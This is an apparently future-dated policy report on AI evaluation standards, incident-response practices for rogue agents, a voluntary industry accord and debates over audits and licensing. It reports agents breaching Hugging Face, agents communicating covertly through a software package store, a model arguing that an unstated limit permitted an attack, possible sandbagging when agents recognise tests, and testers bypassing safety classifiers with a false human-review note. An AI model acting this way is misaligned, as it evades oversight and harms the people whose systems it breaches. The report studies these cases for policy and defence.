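The network completed its first full guidance document when members met in Seoul in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model. The joint exercise had shown that such scoring can be unreliable for agents.

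Members have also published advice on particular problems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report enough for readers to understand a result and use it responsibly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that testing a model alone misses part of the risk, because people use applications built on models.

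For agents, that part includes the tools, the permissions and the scaffold. After San Diego, AISI reported that members agreed on the need to evaluate whole systems but had not settled how to do it. The network has therefore agreed more about automated tests of models than about how to test systems that can send an email or move money.

### Practices for incidents during training and testing

After the summer's accidents, three US government bodies wrote guidance much faster. NIST's centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the guidance particularly concerns models that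 are not yet public and those with reduced safeguards.

The ten voluntary practices cover what an organisation should do before, during and after an incident. Beforehand, it should limit what its agents can do and prepare its staff. It should monitor the agents and protect the monitors from interference. During an incident, it should preserve the evidence and shut the activity down, then check that it has contained the agents before restarting them. Finally, it should coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

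Several of the detailed recommendations match what went wrong at AISI and OpenAI in July:

| Recommendation | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit network access, if possible to approved addresses, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway | AISI's agents had open internet access, and nobody monitored them live |
| State the limits of the task clearly | AISI's instructions did not cover how agents could use the internet |
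| Keep communication between agents to the intended channels | OpenAI's agents used a store of software packages as a message board |
| Create a way for affected outsiders to report incidents | Hugging Face found the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |

The three agencies also advise organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in security. Companies ordinarily expect attacks from outsiders, not from the program they are testing. The agencies recommend blocking ways for an agent to copy a model's parameters or run a model without monitoring, which would help prevent the kind of rogue deployment METR investigated.

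The US agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks the operator's limits or security measures. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) calls these rogue-agent incidents. The limits can be implicit, so an attack can count even if nobody had forbidden it. GPT-6 Astra used that lack of a prohibition as an argument in AISI's simulation. The definition also covers actions other than hacking, such as unauthorised payments or movements of machinery. Organisations should also set criteria for recognising near-misses, which are events that nearly become control incidents.

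An incident caused by hijacking does not count as a control incident, because the agent is following an attacker's instructions. This separates two faults, but the distinction will be hard to apply where agents influence one another. During the Hugging Face attack, many agents acted on messages from other agents. An investigator would have to decide whether those messages were an adversary's instructions or part of a shared failure. The agencies leave a common scale for incident severity to future work, so for now two companies may rate the same event differently.

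Parnes (2026) objects, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend a channel for victims' reports and coordination with victims. But they wrote the advice for the organisation whose agents caused the harm, and that organisation may ignore it. A company in Hugging Face's position gains no right to see the records or even to learn who attacked it.

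In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the technical practices it thinks developers need most urgently and how it will work on them with developers and others. AISI does not want to impose requirements, but it hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal standards. It considers this work urgent because risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model.

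OpenAI published first, on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. OpenAI wants developers to be required to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before they continue it. Its goal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company's advice is useful because it has recent experience of what can go wrong, but it also has an interest in standards that resemble what it already does.

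### Whether standards come too late

AISI accepts that progress has outpaced several risk management practices. The centre held the workshops for Rao and colleagues' document in April and May 2025 and published the results in March 2026, about ten months after the last workshop. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about sevenfold in that time. An evaluator who followed a standard written for last year's agents might set token limits that are far too low, or use tasks that every new model can finish.

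There are also good reasons to take time. The joint exercise showed that experienced testers can read the same record and disagree about whether an agent did harm. Writing a rule before they resolve that disagreement would only hide it. If governments rush to set requirements separately, companies could face what CEPA, a think tank, describes as a patchwork of overlapping tests and confusing standards. A developer that had to pass ten slightly different tests before a release would have less time to spend on each.

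Delay matters more for some standards than for others. Limited permissions, separate credentials and good records made sense before AI agents existed, and they will still be useful when the next model arrives. Specific tasks, token limits and lists of known attacks go out of date within months. NIST and the network could take their time setting standards for permissions, credentials and records, while updating the tasks, limits and attack lists often.

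The October incident practices suggest that this can work. The three agencies were able to produce them about three months after the Hugging Face attack partly because they could build on NIST's cybersecurity framework and its guide to incident handling. Those older texts already covered much of what a company should do, so the agencies could focus on what is different about agents.

It is harder to tell whether any of these standards reduce harm. AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. The NIST report it describes sketches a way to test whether a standard achieves its aims, using a "theory of change", which means setting out in advance how the standard should lead to the intended result and then checking each step. For the incident practices, someone would need to count how many developers restrict their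 agents' internet access and check whether those developers then have fewer incidents. That check would depend on companies reporting their incidents, which the practices recommend but can't require.

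## Who uses the findings, and for what

Developers, governments and lawmakers all cite the work of AISI, METR and NIST's centre. Decisions that changed because of their findings are harder to identify. In most documented cases, a developer fixed a fault that testers had reported to it privately.

### Developers repair what testers find

The clearest case involving an agent is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 and which could use a web browser and a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the US centre found two security flaws. At first neither seemed useful to an attacker because of other protections, but the centre's staff got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. In some circumstances an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using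 and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This attack needed both the software flaws and an agent that obeyed a stranger's instructions, so a test of the model alone would have missed it, and an ordinary software check might have too.

Anthropic used the findings to change its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material. It let AISI and the US centre attack several versions, including prototypes not yet in use. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched that fault. Another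 attack made harmful exchanges look harmless so effectively that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard instead of blocking only that attack.

UK AISI published its own account of this voluntary work with both companies in the same month, September 2025. The cases are good evidence that outside testing can change a product, but companies like to publicise faults they have fixed, so the cases don't reliably show how often this happens. METR's work has had a similar effect at least once, when Anthropic repaired a weakness in its monitoring within a day of David Rein's exercise.

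Developers also publish outside test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 summarised METR's tests, and its card for GPT-6 Astra included results from AISI's supply-chain simulation. Publishing these results doesn't mean the company acted on them, but it lets customers compare them with the company's own.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it attributed the decision to its expectations for future models. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

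### Governments use them for advice and purchasing

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government routinely uses AISI's findings to inform policy and its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. The National Cyber Security Centre works closely with AISI to monitor developments and address threats.

Some of that work is public. In September 2025 the two bodies examined whether companies could handle reports of weak AI safeguards as they handle reports of software faults. In spring 2026 UK AISI shared further work with the cyber centre on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. AISI's tests can help the cyber centre judge which attacks an agent can already carry out, and so which defences matter most. The factsheet gives no example of a finding that changed a warning or policy.

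The letter that AISI's directors sent to the Prime Minister in late November 2026 is a better-documented use, because it reached the person who sets the policy. The government relied partly on the findings to explain its position, but companies' legal duties stayed the same. In the United States, METR's president took its findings on the Hugging Face attack to the Senate, but this has not led to any new legal duties so far either.

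The US centre has a more practical agreement on government purchasing. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, the centre will support evaluation for USAi, a secure platform through which agencies try out and obtain AI. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that USAi's tools include chat, code generation and document summaries, and that the centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

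According to ExecutiveGov, the agreement covers guidelines for assessing a system before an agency starts using it, tools for measuring its performance afterwards, and ways to judge its security, reliability and fitness for that agency's work. Suppose a benefits office wants an agent to read applicants' documents. A high score for summarising text would be little evidence of whether an applicant could hijack the agent with an instruction hidden in a document. The office would need to test that with documents like the ones it receives, and then check whether the agent made more errors on real applications.

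Purchasing gives a government influence without a new law, because an agency can decline to buy a product that does badly in tests. But the announcements came at the start of the work, so they show how the government intends to use the centre's methods, not that a test has stopped a purchase. GSA also wants the partnership to help agencies adopt AI faster. Testing fits that aim well when it helps an agency find the right product for a job, but less well when it might delay every product.

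### What the law requires

Four sets of rules deal with outside evaluation, and they differ in how much a developer must do.

| Rules | When they apply | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025, for companies that sign | Qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers disclose how they use outside assessors |
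| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, with no annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Large developers undergo an annual independent audit |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A signatory chooses its own outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then justify the decision to the European AI Office. Signatories must also give the office any available reports from outside evaluators, though they need not publish them in full.

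The AI Act backs the code with stronger legal powers, which let the European Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model. AISI and the US centre lack these powers. METR's contract work for the AI Office could inform how the Commission uses them.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures to reduce them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess those risks. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company may face a penalty for inventing an outside test. New York has taken much the same approach.

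Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. But an audit differs from a test of an agent. An auditor might check whether the company followed its own safety policy, for example by asking for records of the tests it had promised to run, so a company with a weak policy could pass easily. An evaluator such as AISI would give the agent a difficult task and see what it did. It could find a danger that the policy never mentioned, but it might learn little about the company's procedures.

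None of the four appears to make AISI, METR or NIST's centre an official evaluator. The EU code sets conditions for any evaluator, such as relevant expertise and the ability to protect confidential information. NIST's guidance can matter indirectly in California, where developers must explain how their frameworks take national and international standards into account.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

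On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), Microsoft did not sign, and the document is under 400 words.

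The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company will have:

- controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
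- an independent committee of its board that receives reports from the teams and the auditor

Under the voluntary agreement, the company picks the auditor and the findings go to the company's own board. The published terms don't require the company to release them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) gives the same account of the agreement and found no penalty for breaking it.

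In December the signatories agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has promised to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the company will aim to hold the first board review. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

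This order is awkward because an auditor hired in December will start before the company must have the standards to check its controls against. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess the controls by examining records for a few weeks, while monitoring suggests continuous work.

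METR could carry out such an assessment, but it has not accepted money from AI companies, so an ordinary paid contract would break with its practice. The word "partner" in the September text could include unpaid work of the kind METR already does. Commercial firms are more obvious candidates. One is the assessment company Schellman. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Schellman sells this kind of service and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

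### The case for voluntary partnership

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though it leaves questions unanswered.

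The best argument for partnership is that outside testers do better work when companies help them. The US centre and AISI found faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products because the companies let them examine systems closely and answered their questions. A company that expected a fine for every fault might hand over only what the law required. Testing methods also change quickly, and a legal requirement could keep a poor method in use for years.

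Duball quotes Trump giving a different reason in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said outsiders find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a better argument for giving outsiders more time and access than for leaving the work to the companies.

Partnership is weak because a company can leave when the results become unwelcome. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish companies that broke the accord, and noted that an audit would not by itself prevent incidents. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. The pressure to comply may therefore depend on the threat of regulation, which the accord is meant to make unnecessary. The accord states that its steps might later become law.

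Some industry leaders want something between a pledge and a law. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The financial authority is a private body supervised by a government agency. American brokerage firms generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could join or leave freely would lack most of that power.

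### The case for compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory checks point first to the companies that would never volunteer, which may have the poorest safeguards. A legal duty would also stop a company from withdrawing halfway through, which METR's four participants were free to do in early 2026.

Illinois has adopted this view for large developers, and other governments want it adopted internationally. According to New Vision, over 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, declared on 21 September 2026 that developers should have to submit their leading models to testing and independent review. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States did not sign. Britain's absence is notable because it runs the best-funded public testing body and has seen both what voluntary access can achieve and, recently, what it is like to lose it.

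A duty to hire an auditor would achieve little if the auditor saw only public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It argues that even the best outside assessments at the time lacked features normal in established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system at the lowest to continuous checking at the highest, designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

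METR's team inside Anthropic has moved closer to that kind of access since the paper appeared in January. But few people can do this work, and METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for its study of one company's research. If every large developer needed an audit by the same date, some might hire firms that understand corporate procedures but can't tell whether an agent is cheating. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. She also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

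Another objection is that audits don't change the incentives that lead companies to take risks. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. But liability and audits can support each other, since a court could use an auditor's report to establish what a company knew before an accident.

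### The case for a licence to release

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a public authority had approved it. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, comes close to licensing because it would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

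The case for licensing models before release is that some releases, such as those of open-weight models, can't be undone, so a warning in the next annual audit would come too late. A licence would also require the developer to show that the model was safe enough, whereas today an outsider usually has to find evidence that it is dangerous. Governments already require this kind of approval for new medicines and aircraft.

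A licence needs a pass mark, and agent tests are often too imprecise to provide one. Suppose the authority refused any agent that completed a simulated attack in five or more of ten attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would have about one chance in six of passing. If the developer could submit it three times, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about 42%. More attempts in each test would reduce this problem, but would not help with an agent that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

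Requiring a licence to release a model would also have come too late to prevent the worst accidents of July 2026. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale, and OpenAI was still testing it. To prevent such an accident, the authority would also have to control training and internal testing, which would give it a great deal of power over a few companies. The order that forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, for a reason the government kept secret at the time, shows why licensing decisions would need published grounds and a right of appeal.

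### When a good result becomes an endorsement

With all three approaches, people may read too much into a favourable result. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. If the major risks lie outside that scope, customers may mistake the limited finding for approval of the whole system. METR had a similar concern when it warned readers not to call its early work an audit.

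In AISI's October study, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 300 simulated runs. A salesperson could truthfully say that a British government institute had tested the model and found no such attacks. The customer might not learn that the test covered only one kind of situation, or that the institute could not tell whether the result came from better training or from the model recognising the test.

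The risk is greater when the check has more authority. A paragraph in a system card may impress a few specialists, but a government licence would show everyone that the product had passed. The licence could also lead companies that buy the agent to give it wider permissions or monitor it less.

Desai proposes that reports state who did the work, what they examined, what they left out, and any commercial ties they have to the developer. Evaluators also need to be free to publish unfavourable findings, because readers can't interpret a good result if bad ones stay private. The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* would help readers see how thorough a check was. They would need careful labelling, because a buyer could easily mistake a high level of assurance for a high level of safety, even though a very thorough audit may find that an agent is dangerous.
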